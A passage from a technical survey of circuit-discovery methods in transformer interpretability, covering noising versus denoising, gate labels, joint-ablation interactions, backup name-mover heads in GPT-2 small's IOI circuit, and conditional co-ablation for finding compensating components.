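In BACKUP, the logit is A + 1.5s − 0.75sA. Only the last term couples A to s, so the relevant second derivative is −0.75. A changes by 2 and s by 1, so the interaction is 2 × (−0.75) × 1 = −1.5, as in the table. Zhang and Wang's reliability score did not detect this interaction because it uses only the curvature along A's own change.

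INT is therefore zero if the component doesn't change between the inputs, if nothing else changes, or if the effects of the two changes add up. It is small when the prompts are nearly identical, because both changes are small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved six IOI heads from their clean to their corrupted activations, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

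Using similar prompts to avoid the interaction can make the ranking miss relevant heads. With swapped names, none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26 by NIE, including 5.5, which ranks second with three new names. Swapping still leaves one name repeated, so it changes less of what these heads respond to. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences between prompts for exploratory work, partly because noising tends to be too sensitive and denoising not sensitive enough, and small differences help with both. For testing a finished circuit, they recommend corrupted prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

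Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers can test their methods on a model whose correct circuit is known in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 such models from a benchmark and found no measurable interaction in 99 of them. Tracr keeps each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can arise only if an operation combines the patched component's output with something else that the corruption changed, as when it compares two counts. A method could therefore do well on most of these models without being able to handle redundancy.

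### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Heimersheim and Nanda explained the difference between noising and denoising in terms of AND and OR gates. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, build on this to label a circuit's connections. In an AND gate, such as BOTH-INPUTS, the receiving component has an effect only if all its inputs are present. In an OR gate, such as EITHER-INPUT, one input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own share, and the inputs have an INT of 0.

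Patching connections one at a time by noising reveals every AND and ADDER input, and doing so by denoising reveals every OR and ADDER input. How much of the remaining gate a search recovers depends on how it works. Chen and colleagues compare three kinds:

| Search method | Noising: AND | Noising: OR | Denoising: AND | Denoising: OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search (ACDC) | all inputs | one input | one input | all inputs |
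| Gradient estimate | all inputs | none | none | all inputs |
| Learned mask (EdgePruning) | all inputs | one input | one input | all inputs |

Gradient estimates, ACDC and EdgePruning all recover ADDER gates fully with either noising or denoising. They differ on OR gates under noising. A gradient estimate treats every other connection as intact, so it finds neither input. ACDC removes connections one after another and leaves them removed. It discards the first OR input because the output doesn't change, then keeps the second because removing that too would change the output. EdgePruning learns how much of each connection to keep, and its training objective rewards accuracy and small circuits. One OR input is enough for accuracy and a second would only make the circuit larger, so it keeps one. Which input survives depends on the search order in ACDC and on the starting values in EdgePruning.

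Chen and colleagues checked these predictions on a one-layer transformer with two heads that always output 1. They made the transformer act as each gate in turn by changing what follows the heads. For the ADDER gate, they raised one head's output to 1.5, so the network outputs 2.5 when both heads are active and 1.5 or 1 when only one is. The searches recovered the inputs as predicted. The design comes from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), where none of the three search methods studied found both inputs to an OR gate that computes the same function as EITHER-INPUT.

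Chen and colleagues run each search in both directions to recover all three kinds of gate. ACDC adds the two changes in KL divergence and keeps a connection if the sum exceeds a threshold. The gradient method adds an estimate from the corrupted run to the usual one from the clean run. In EITHER-INPUT, the gradient for a is 0 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run, so a's total score is 1. For EdgePruning, they learn two masks separately and average them, because optimising both aims at once makes the gradients interfere.

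Chen and colleagues then compare the two circuits to identify the gates. They label a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. The labels depend on the sizes of the circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will include weak ADDER connections that the denoising circuit leaves out, and these will be mislabeled AND. They therefore give both circuits the same number of connections, a choice they based on comparing a 100-connection IOI circuit with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 connections.

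A yes-or-no label loses information even with equal sizes. In BACKUP, A scores 0.5 by noising and 2 by denoising. With a threshold of 0.4 for both, A would look like an ADDER input, and with a threshold of 1 it would look like an OR input.

### Faithful circuits and complete ones

The choice between restoring and removing components matters for judging circuits as well as for finding them. A circuit is *faithful* if it reproduces the behaviour when everything outside it is corrupted. Chen and colleagues call it *complete* if removing it destroys the behaviour. In EITHER-INPUT, a circuit with only one of the two inputs is faithful but incomplete. The smallest faithful circuit contains every AND and ADDER input but only one input to each OR gate, while the smallest complete circuit contains every OR and ADDER input but only one input to each AND gate.

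Chen and colleagues tested the combined search in GPT-2 small on IOI, greater-than and a task in which the model must choose between words such as "themselves" and "herself". They compared circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. At equal sizes, removing a circuit found with both directions damaged the behaviour more than removing one found by noising alone. The gap was widest for the gradient method, as expected, because that method finds no OR inputs with noising.

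Chen and colleagues also ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the connections on which pairs of the resulting circuits disagreed. If noising keeps an arbitrary input from each OR gate, repeated searches should disagree more, and they did. For IOI circuits of 5,000 connections, noising alone produced more disagreements on average than the combined search: 127 more with ACDC, 510 more with EdgePruning and 15 more with the gradient method. Chen and colleagues say that the gap widens in larger circuits because these contain more OR gates, but the gap hardly changes relative to circuit size. With EdgePruning, it was about 8 connections per hundred in the smallest IOI circuits and 10 in the largest.

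Combining noising and denoising clearly improved faithfulness only for the gradient method. With ACDC and EdgePruning, noising alone did about as well, and denoising alone did worse for all three methods. Chen and colleagues accept that this makes it hard to show that their circuits are better. Their analysis also predicts this result, because a faithful circuit needs only one input to each OR gate.

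In the labelled IOI circuit, OR gates mostly had inputs from heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, while AND gates mostly combined different roles. For example, an induction head needed both duplicate-token and previous-token heads. This pattern is encouraging because the labelling procedure doesn't use the heads' roles. The three name movers combine at the output as an ADDER gate, but this is nearly guaranteed because the final residual stream is a sum.

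It remains unclear how common each gate is, because the measured proportions reflect the search method at least as much as the model. With ACDC, the three gates were about equally frequent, while the other two methods produced far fewer OR gates.

### Components with several roles

Chen and colleagues did not test whether the labels hold up when a component plays several roles. Suppose x, y and z all equal s, and a single later component computes

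C = xy + min(1, x + z)

Here x is one input to an AND gate and one input to an OR gate. The clean value of C is 2. Removing x lowers C to 1, and restoring x in the corrupted run raises C from 0 to 1. The effect has size 1 in both directions, so x gets the label ADDER and an INT of 0, although neither of its roles is additive. The positive interaction from the AND gate cancels the negative one from the OR gate.

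Chen and colleagues label connections, which solves this if the two parts of C are separate components, because x then has one connection to each and both connections get the right label. Labelling connections doesn't help when a single component combines its inputs in both ways, as an MLP layer with thousands of neurons could easily do.

The IOI results also give reason for caution about using the sign of INT to infer a relationship between particular heads. INT measures how a head interacts with the rest of the model and doesn't identify which other heads are responsible. The four backups that resemble name movers all have a negative INT, which suggests that they are redundant with the name movers, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of them have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present.

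The labels may also become outdated when a model is fine-tuned. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, used the combined search to follow circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B during fine-tuning. The important connections moved substantially, more among attention components than among MLPs. This happened even on a pronoun task that the model already got right more than 85 percent of the time. Comparing the circuits for two tasks as logical formulas also required treating every ADDER gate as either AND or OR, which discards partial contributions.

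Gates in series are a more basic problem, because the 2025 analysis assumes that each receiving component connects directly to the output. Suppose that G = min(1, a + b) and the logit is G × c, where a, b and c all equal s, which is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Removing a from the clean run changes nothing, because b keeps G at 1. Restoring a in the corrupted run raises G to 1, but the logit stays at 0 because c is still 0. Testing one connection at a time therefore misses a and b, whether by removal or restoration.

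When an effect on an intermediate component doesn't carry through to the output, Mueller suggests measuring the intermediate component itself. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M contained a unit that promotes the next item, but nothing that fed into it. Mueller repeated the search with that unit's activation as the target instead of the logit difference, and found a chain of earlier units that detect particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. In the network above, restoring either a or b and measuring G would likewise show an effect of 1. A researcher who doesn't know to measure G can still find a and b by removing both in the same run, which lowers the logit from 1 to 0.

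## What does ablating components together reveal?

*Joint ablation* removes a set of components in the same run, so none of them can make up for the loss of another. The effect of removing a set S is

E(S) = output of the intact model − output with every component in S ablated

For two components, the *interaction* is the part of the joint effect that the two separate effects do not add up to:

I(a, b) = E(a, b) − E(a) − E(b)

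| Network | Components removed | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACKUP | A and B | 0.5 | 2 | +1.5 |
| EITHER-INPUT | a and b | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| BOTH-INPUTS | a and b | 2 | 1 | −1 |

In each network, removing both components takes the logit to 0, so the joint effect is the pair's total contribution. It doesn't show how much each component contributed.

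The interaction also equals the increase in one component's effect when the other is removed. In BACKUP, removing B has an effect of 0 while A is present and 1.5 once A is gone. Removing A has an effect of 0.5 while B is present and 2 once B is gone. That 2 is A's direct effect, which appears because nothing is left to compensate. This interaction has the opposite sign to INT, the interaction between one component and the rest of the model, which was −1.5 for A.

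### Interactions among three or more components

With three components, the pairs may not account for everything either. The three-way interaction is what remains:

I(a, b, c) = E(a, b, c) − E(a, b) − E(a, c) − E(b, c) + E(a) + E(b) + E(c)

For a set T of any size, the formula is

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) × E(R)

where the sum runs over every subset R of T, and |T| and |R| are the numbers of components in each. Mathematicians call this calculation Möbius inversion. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* proves that the effect of a set equals its members' separate effects plus the interactions of all its subsets with two or more members.

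Suppose we remove a, b and C together in EITHER-INPUT. Their separate effects are 0, 0 and 1, and the only nonzero pairwise interaction is +1, between a and b. These add up to 2, but removing all three can only cause a loss of 1. The three-way interaction is −1 because removing both inputs causes the same loss as removing C, and the lower-order terms count that loss twice.

Ablating components only singly or in pairs can miss redundancy altogether. If C were min(1, a + b + c), with all three inputs equal to 1, removing any one or two of them would leave C at 1. Every individual effect and pairwise interaction would be 0, and the three-way interaction would account for the entire effect of 1.

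### What the sign of an interaction means

If two components both help, and ablating them together does more damage than the sum of ablating each alone, that usually means they can substitute for each other. Less damage than the sum usually means one depends on the other. In BOTH-INPUTS, b contributes nothing once a is gone. A chain gives the same result. Removing a does damage of 1, removing C does damage of 1, and removing both still does damage of 1.

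"Redundancy" is the wrong name for joint damage that falls below the sum of the separate damages. Among the small networks, the name would apply to BOTH-INPUTS, where the second removal adds nothing to the first even though neither input can do the other's work. It would not apply to EITHER-INPUT, where either input can replace the other completely.

The usual reading can also fail when one component opposes the answer. In Rushing and Nanda's example, P adds 1 and N cancels 0.7 of it. Removing P lowers their total contribution by 0.3, removing N raises it by 0.7, and removing both lowers it by 0.3. The interaction is +0.7, which has the sign of substitution even though N never replaces P's contribution. It is positive because N has nothing to cancel once P is removed.

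Whether components look redundant also depends on the metric. Suppose two heads each add 2 to a logit difference of 3, and neither affects the other. Removing one leaves 1, so the model still answers correctly, while removing both leaves −1. The logit difference shows no interaction, but the heads look perfectly redundant when measured by accuracy on this prompt, which falls only when both are removed. Accuracy can also hide redundancy, because it can't fall below zero even if a second removal does more damage.

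### Comparing a circuit with the model under every removal

Chen and colleagues' test of completeness removes only the whole circuit. Wang and colleagues had already proposed a stricter standard for the IOI circuit. It requires the circuit and the full model to respond alike to every possible removal.

Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model and C the circuit, with every head outside it held at its mean. For each subset K of the circuit, they calculate

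incompleteness score = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

A complete circuit should have a low score for every K. If K is empty, the score measures faithfulness. The IOI circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, so it preserved 87 percent of the behaviour.

For example, a circuit for EITHER-INPUT that contains a and C but omits b has an incompleteness score of 1, because removing a lowers the circuit's logit from 1 to 0 while the full network's logit stays at 1. Likewise, a circuit for BACKUP that contains only A reproduces the network's logit of 2, but removing A lowers the circuit's logit to 0 and the network's only to 1.5.

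A 26-head circuit has about 67 million subsets, far too many to test them all, so Wang and colleagues removed ten random subsets, each functional group in turn, and sets they built greedily. At each step of the greedy search, they drew ten of the remaining heads at random and added the best one to the set. They describe the aim as finding the highest incompleteness score, but their printed algorithm chooses the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own logit difference.

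The random subsets and the functional groups all gave small scores, but the greedy search found sets with scores as high as 3.09. These sets mixed heads from several groups. One contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The circuit and the model can therefore respond very differently to the same ablation, but Wang and colleagues couldn't interpret these sets or explain the difference.

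They ran the same tests on a simpler circuit that left out the backup and negative name movers and a few other heads. It was more faithful, with a logit difference within 0.1 of the model's. Removing whole groups readily showed that it was incomplete, but the greedy search found similarly high incompleteness scores for both circuits. Removing whole groups, the easier test, was therefore more useful than the greedy search for comparing these two circuits.

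Wang and colleagues also used joint ablation to check that the circuit contained no unnecessary heads. A head passes if removing it matters after some set K of other heads has been removed. Induction head 5.9 passed because removing it lowered the circuit's logit difference from 4.07 to 3.33 once both negative name movers were gone. Backup head 9.0 only just passed, as removing it after the other name-moving heads lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41. The test is lenient because a head needs only one such set to pass. The completeness test is stricter, since a single unfavourable set is enough to show that a circuit is incomplete.

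### Removing the IOI circuit costs more than removing every head

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effects of ablating several heads together on the same 1,000 IOI prompt pairs they had used for single heads, again replacing each head's output with its output on the corrupted prompt. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the average logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the 26 heads lowered it more than ablating all 144 on 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

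| Heads removed | Loss in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The circuit's 26 heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

The two separate losses add up to 6.19, so the interaction between the circuit and the remaining heads is about −2.5. The other heads help the model predict the right name when the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong one when the circuit is removed, and removing them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08.

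This result makes it risky to measure a circuit's importance as a share of the whole, because the 26 heads would account for 129 percent of the effect of all the heads. It also complicates the completeness test, where the score under this kind of ablation would be 1.08 if K were the whole circuit. The rest of the model does worse here than having no heads at all, but because the score is an absolute value, it doesn't distinguish this from the rest of the model filling in for the circuit.

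All 36 pairings of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head have a negative interaction. The strongest is −0.503, between S-inhibition head 8.6 and induction head 5.5. Their separate effects are 1.214 and 1.082, which add up to about 2.30, but removing both heads together has an effect of about 1.79. This fits the circuit Wang and colleagues described, in which the S-inhibition heads use information from the earlier groups.

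All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have a positive interaction, but these heads do not substitute for each other. In the intact model, negative name mover 10.7 lowers the logit difference by 1.25. When S-inhibition head 8.6 is removed, 10.7 lowers the logit difference by only 0.62. The harm depends on the S-inhibition head, so the interaction is positive for the same reason as in the example of P and N.

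### Only some of the backups gain importance

If the backup name movers substitute for the name movers, removing a backup should hurt performance more after the name movers are removed. The table compares each backup's effect before and after all three name movers are removed. The second effect is the first plus the backup's interaction with the name movers.

| Backup head | Behaves like a name mover | Loss from removing it, name movers intact | Loss from removing it, name movers gone |
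|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Yes | 0.113 | 0.098 |
| 10.1 | Yes | 0.110 | 0.127 |
| 9.0 | Yes | −0.024 | −0.015 |
| 10.6 | Yes | 0.177 | 0.274 |
| 9.7 | No | 0.336 | 0.364 |
| 10.2 | No | 0.052 | 0.312 |
| 11.9 | No | 0.045 | 0.111 |
| 11.2 | No | −0.359 | 0.237 |

Of the heads that behave most like name movers, only head 10.6 gains much. The largest gains are in head 10.2, which attends equally to both names, and head 11.2, which goes from harming the answer to helping it. Behaving like a name mover is therefore a poor predictor of whether a head compensates.

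Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 may still be useful as backups, despite their results in the table. Wang and colleagues chose the backups by their direct effects after removing the name movers, while the table gives total effects, which further compensation can reduce. If several backups can replace both the name movers and one another, removing just one backup has little effect, as with the third input to min(1, a + b + c). Testing this would require removing several backups along with the name movers.

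Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found substitution in the greater-than task. Hanna and colleagues had described the early MLPs in GPT-2 small as mostly a chain, in which each relies on those before it. The interactions of MLP 0 with MLPs 1, 2 and 3 are all negative, as expected in a chain. But removing MLP 1 lowers performance by 0.374, removing MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517, and removing both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. MLPs 2 and 3 have a smaller positive interaction of 0.134. The effects are averages over 1,000 prompts, and the signs were the same with resample ablation instead of mean ablation.

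### Joint damage in small trained transformers

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) reports a much larger gap between separate and joint effects. Ye trained four-layer transformers to sort or reverse lists of three to seven integers, then tested them on longer lists. Each model had 16 attention heads and 4 MLPs, for a total of 20 components. Ye ranked the components in two ways, by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights and by how much accuracy fell when each was ablated. The gradient measure differs from attribution patching, which uses activation-based estimates. Ye called components that ranked at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation "Gradient Bloats".

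On the sorting task, removing a single Bloat lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing all of a model's Bloats together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye divides the second figure by the first and concludes that the joint damage is 14 times what the individual results predict.

That ratio exaggerates the interaction because it compares the joint loss with the average of the separate losses rather than their sum. Removing 14 independent components would also give a ratio of 14. The paper doesn't give the size of the sets alongside these results, but it counts 35 Bloat heads across the ten sorting models, or 3.5 per model. At that average, the separate losses would add up to about 11 points, making the joint loss about four times their sum. In a separate experiment, removing only the top two Bloats caused an average loss of 25.4 points, also about four times the 6.2 we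 would expect from two losses of 3.1.

A fourfold excess is still substantial, but the excess varied widely between models. In one model, accuracy fell by an average of 9 points when components were ablated separately and by 14 when they were ablated together. This is less than the sum of the separate losses, which would be at least 18 points for two or more components. In two other models, joint ablation reduced accuracy to zero, so the measured loss may understate the damage.

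Ye concludes that the Bloats form a redundant circuit whose members compensate for one another. The positive interaction supports this, but an answer counts as accurate only if the entire list is right. Several independent contributions could therefore produce the same interaction if losing any one of them is too small a change to cause an error but losing them all is enough. Measuring the interaction in logits would help rule out this explanation.

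The Bloats are also concentrated in the second layer, which contained 21 of the 35. That layer had 40 heads across the ten models, so joint ablation often removed about half of it. Ye doesn't report the effect of removing equally large random sets of heads from the same layers.

### Choosing which sets to remove

GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Testing every triple on 1,000 prompts would take nearly half a billion runs, even without MLPs or separate token positions. For larger sets, testing every combination soon becomes impossible, so researchers need some way to choose which ones to test.

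Wang and colleagues grouped components by function, which requires knowing a good deal about the circuit beforehand. Their greedy search suggests that the most revealing sets may combine components from different functional groups.

Another approach is to look for heads that are active together. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) recorded the largest attention weight each head assigned on 2,000 prompts, then marked the head as focused or unfocused relative to its own median. A statistical model estimated how strongly each head's state depended on the others', and a clustering algorithm used these estimates to group the heads.

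Heads can be active together without contributing to the same behaviour, for instance because they respond to the same input. Xu therefore put each group through a *closure test*, which zero-ablates the group and compares the damage with that from ablating five random sets of the same number of heads. A group passes if ablating it causes more damage than ablating the random sets, as measured by prediction loss, accuracy and the correct token's logit.

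Groups from OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B passed on both artificial and natural text. The clearest result came from ten heads in the first two layers of OLMo. Removing them lowered accuracy on natural text from 27.8 to 10.4 percent and increased the loss by 1.435, whereas removing any of the random sets slightly reduced the loss.

A group of heads from OLMoE-1B-7B failed the joint ablation test. OLMoE-1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. Xu sorted the prompts by which MLPs the model used, and in one category the clusters of heads matched known head types better than random divisions of the prompts could explain. But removing that category's group of 22 heads *reduced* the loss by 0.647 on those prompts and by 1.245 on the others, so the heads were not jointly supporting the model's predictions even though the statistical pattern was real.

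Researchers can also choose which components to ablate together without running the model on any text. Wang (*The Communication Map of a Transformer*, 2026) used GPT-2 small's weights to calculate how closely the directions each attention head writes to match those that later heads read from. Wang then used the strongest connections to group the heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads included all five induction heads that standard behavioural tests had identified.

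To test this community, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by the same tokens repeated. The drop in prediction loss from the first block to the second measures how well the model copies from context. Freezing all 30 heads at their average outputs removed 94.7 percent of this drop, while freezing only the five induction heads removed 60.8 percent. Wang attributes the difference to redundancy among the other 25 heads, each of which has almost no effect on its own.

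That conclusion also requires measuring the effect of removing the 25 heads while leaving the five induction heads in place. If this causes a drop of about 34 percent, the two groups' effects simply add up. If it causes almost no drop, the 25 matter only when the induction heads are gone, as backups would. Finding that each of the 25 has a small effect when removed alone doesn't distinguish these cases, because the heads could be redundant with one another or make small contributions that add up.

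A closure test has the same limitation. It can show that a group matters, but not that its members interact, because it doesn't compare the group's joint effect with the members' separate effects.

### Controls for a large drop

Removing many components can damage a model in ways unrelated to the task, and removing eleven MLPs from GPT-2 may have done this. A joint effect is informative only when compared with the effects of other removals that disturb the model about as much.

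Random sets of equal size are the simplest comparison, but the layers they come from also matter. On artificial text, Xu removed 25 heads spread across seven layers of Pythia and increased the loss by 2.69. Removing random sets of 25 heads from the same seven layers increased it by 1.47 on average, so more than half of the damage was not specific to the group. The controls for the ten-head group in OLMo can come from anywhere in the model, so some of the group's apparent specificity could be due to its position in the first two layers, whose outputs feed everything later. Wang's controls for the 30-head community had the same number of heads in each layer as the community, and removing them destroyed a median of only 1.9 percent of the copying gain. This is much stronger evidence that the community matters for copying in particular.

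Both studies used only five random control sets per test, so a candidate group no different from the controls would still do the most damage one time in six. Xu reports that the OLMo group's effect on loss was 36 standard deviations from the control average, but acknowledges that this figure is so large partly because the five controls happened to have similar effects. Effect sizes are more useful here than the number of standard deviations.

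It also helps to check whether the model can do the task before ablation. OLMo gave the right token on only 1 percent of Xu's artificial prompts with nothing ablated, so a rise in loss on those prompts is little evidence of how the model performs the task.

Using several metrics can guard against misleading results, but they need careful interpretation. Removing a nine-head group from Pythia on natural text lowered the correct token's logit by 3.00 but increased the loss by only 0.05. Xu takes this as a sign that later components partly reconstructed the lost output. A simpler explanation is that most of the logits fell by similar amounts, which has little effect on the softmax probabilities. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct token, so that log-probability fell by only 0.05 on average. Accuracy fell from 27.9 to 21.1 percent, so the heads had some effect, but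 the gap between the changes in logit and loss is not evidence of redundancy.

Even ablating sets with the same number of heads may disturb the model by very different amounts, because some heads write much longer vectors than others. A size-matched perturbation controls for this by adding a random change of the same length as the change the ablation caused. Wang's experiments on directions in the residual stream show why length matters. Deleting two random directions from GPT-2 small's stream destroyed 0.2 percent of the copying gain, while deleting the two with the most variation on natural text destroyed 87.4 percent. The second deletion also raised the loss on ordinary text by 7.0, so it damaged the model's predictions generally. Deleting two directions Wang selected for their role in copying destroyed 92.3 percent of the gain and raised the loss by 1.6. If the only comparison had been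 with random directions, both of these larger effects would have looked specific to copying.

Random sets are equally useful for judging what a circuit can do on its own. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rai and Ganguly, 2026) studies a transformer that identifies particle jets produced by top quarks. A circuit made up of six of the model's sixteen attention heads retained 97.3 percent of the full model's score for separating these jets from others. About one in 25 random six-head sets did at least as well, which puts the circuit at the 96th percentile.

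## Which components take over after a known set is removed?

Zero-ablating the three name movers in GPT-2 small lowers the IOI logit difference by 0.28, and zero-ablating the eight backup name movers lowers it by 0.30. Gong and colleagues found that zero-ablating all eleven heads together lowers it by 1.30. They could run that experiment only because Wang and colleagues had already listed the backups. For most behaviours nobody has such a list, though a researcher may know some of the main components. Gong and colleagues propose a method called *conditional co-ablation*, which starts from the known components (the *primary set*) and looks for others that become important once the primary set is removed.

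### Ablating each candidate twice

The researcher ablates each candidate once in the intact model and once in a model that has already lost the primary set. The score is the difference:

growth = size of the candidate's effect without the primary set − size of its effect with the primary set

This takes two runs per candidate. Scoring all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 48 prompts took six minutes on one GPU.

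| Network | Removed first | Candidate | Effect before | Effect after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACKUP | A | B | 0 | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| BACKUP | B | A | 0.5 | 2 | +1.5 |
| EITHER-INPUT | a | b | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| EITHER-INPUT | a | C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| BOTH-INPUTS | a | b | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The method finds B in BACKUP, which most earlier methods missed, and it also finds b in EITHER-INPUT, where path patching gave 0. In BOTH-INPUTS, b is useless without a, so its growth is negative and it ranks at the bottom.

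The first two rows have the same growth, so the score shows that A and B can substitute for each other but not which one performs the function in the intact network. The analyst makes that distinction when choosing the primary set.

Ranking components by growth also misses one kind of repair. A component that suppresses the answer less after the ablation restores part of it, but ranks near the bottom. In Rushing and Nanda's example of erasure, N cancels part of P's output. Removing N has an effect of size 0.7 while P is present and no effect once P is gone, so N's growth is −0.7.

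### What scores on the intact model can miss

Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component. Let q be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is gone. Two candidates, b and n, both output 1, and

logit = q + (1 − q) × b

In the intact network q is 1, so the logit is 1 whatever b outputs. The two candidates, b and n, have the same output, a gradient of zero and no effect when ablated, so any score computed from those three facts must rate them equally. When the primary set is removed, q is 0 and b supplies the whole logit. Ablating b then lowers the logit by 1, while ablating n still has no effect.

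The proof covers only scores that use these measurements of one candidate at a time. The intact network does contain evidence about b in how b interacts with q. If we raise q slightly, the gradient with respect to b becomes negative, while the gradient with respect to n stays at zero.

Real backups are also not perfectly dormant. Gong and colleagues scaled down the name movers' outputs in steps of a quarter and measured how much removing a documented backup hurt performance. The average effect rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These increases are nearly equal, so there is no sign of a threshold at which the backups switch on. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that such components should not be called "dormant" at all.

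### Adding up every interaction with the removed set

A second proof explains what the change in a candidate's effect contains. Suppose that the primary set is {s, t} and the candidate is u. The joint effect of removing all three is the sum of their separate effects and all their interactions. Subtracting the joint effect of s and t cancels every term that doesn't involve u, which leaves

effect of u after s and t are gone = E(u) + I(u, s) + I(u, t) + I(u, s, t)

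The change from E(u) is therefore the sum of u's interactions with every non-empty subset of the primary set. The same cancellation works for a primary set of any size.

This matters in the network C = min(1, a + b + c), where every pairwise interaction is 0. Removing the primary set, a and b, raises c's effect from 0 to 1, entirely because of the three-way interaction. Measuring this rise doesn't require measuring the pairs first. On IOI, however, higher-order interactions made little difference to the ranking. A version of the score that used only pairs recovered the backups almost as well, though it needed 567 runs instead of 283.

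Because the result is a sum, positive and negative interactions can cancel. The search can also miss backups when more than one remains active. If we add a fourth input, so that C = min(1, a + b + c + d), removing a and b leaves both c and d active. Removing just one of them still doesn't change C, so neither one's effect grows. Gong and colleagues suggest repeating the search with a larger primary set, but here the first search gives no reason to add c rather than an irrelevant component.

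### Measuring an effect without knowing the answer

In the small networks, the size of an effect is just the change in one logit. A language model has tens of thousands of logits, and Gong and colleagues wanted a measure that doesn't depend on knowing which word is right. Let v be the change in each word's logit and p the word's probability in the intact model. Then

size = Σ p × (v − average v)²

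where the average is also weighted by p. This is the variance of the logit changes, with likely words counting more. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.8 and "John" 0.2. Lowering only the logit of "Mary" by 1 has a size of 0.16. Lowering both by 1 has a size of 0, which is correct because the probabilities don't change. A change of 1 in the logit of a word with probability 0.001 barely registers.

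The weights come from the Fisher information matrix from statistics. For small changes, half the measured size approximately equals the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. Ablations are often too large for that approximation, so Gong and colleagues use the measure only as a common scale for both states of the model.

The measure ignores whether a change helps or harms the right answer. A head that starts to work against "Mary" when the name movers are removed would also show growth. For every documented backup in IOI, less than 1 percent of the squared effect lay along the difference between the two names. Gong and colleagues see this as a reason to use the measure, since a score tied to that difference could miss most of what the backups do. Determining whether a high-scoring head supports the behaviour therefore requires a separate test.

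### Recovering the IOI backups

Gong and colleagues tested the ranking by using the three name movers as the primary set and looking for the eight documented backups among the other 141 heads. They scored the ranking by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

Ranking heads by growth, the size of their effect after removal minus its size before, scored 0.941. AtP*, the gradient method with separate passes for each layer, scored 0.665 on the intact model, the highest of the standard attribution scores. Ranking heads only by the size of their effect after removal scored 0.758, because this also gives high ranks to heads that were already important. Taking the difference between AtP* scores before and after removal reached 0.938. Comparing effects before and after removal therefore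 matters most, and either ablation or AtP* can be used to measure them.

An AUC of 0.941 still leaves many errors at the top of the list. The first eight heads include only four of the eight backups, and the first twenty include about six. Vaidyanathan and colleagues had also found that only four of the eight clearly gained importance. Dividing the two sizes instead of subtracting them raises the AUC to 0.984 and puts all eight backups in the first twenty. Gong and colleagues prefer subtraction because a ratio is unstable when the intact effect is close to zero, and because their result about interactions applies to the difference.

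Their best control tests whether any sufficiently damaging ablation would produce the same ranking. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the task and in how far they moved the output. With each of these sets as the primary set, the AUC averaged 0.40, which is worse than chance, so the recovered ranking depends on which heads are removed. Using just one of the three name movers as the primary set still gave an AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowered it to 0.74.

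The final normalisation and the ones inside the network could also have produced growth by rescaling everything after the ablation. When Gong and colleagues froze the normalisation divisors at their original values, the backups kept about 80 percent of their growth, the average growth of the other heads fell below zero, and the AUC rose to 0.983. Rescaling therefore did not account for most of the backups' growth, and it had made them harder to distinguish from the other heads.

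The documented labels give growth an advantage, because a method that starts by removing the name movers partly repeats the search that produced those labels. Ranking heads by the change in their direct effect on the two names scores 0.971, slightly better than growth, but requires knowing the right and wrong answers.

Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set without removing anything. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and tend to copy what they attend to, but contribute little in the intact model. They found five, three of which were documented backups. Growth scored 0.983 on this set and single ablation scored 0.444, so the main result doesn't depend on how the original labels were chosen.

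Measurements on the intact model also identify the backups better than the figure of 0.665 suggests. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output rises and falls with that of the name movers, a form of *co-activation*, scores 0.93. Ranking them by attention to the right name scores 0.96. The proof covers neither measure. However, all eight backups are in the last three layers, and both measures benefit from favouring late heads. When only heads in those layers are ranked, co-activation falls to 0.776 and attention to 0.788, while growth still scores 0.909.

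### Preventing a component from responding

A component that gains importance may not be the one repairing the behaviour. To test this, Gong and colleagues ablate the primary set and freeze a candidate at its output from the intact run:

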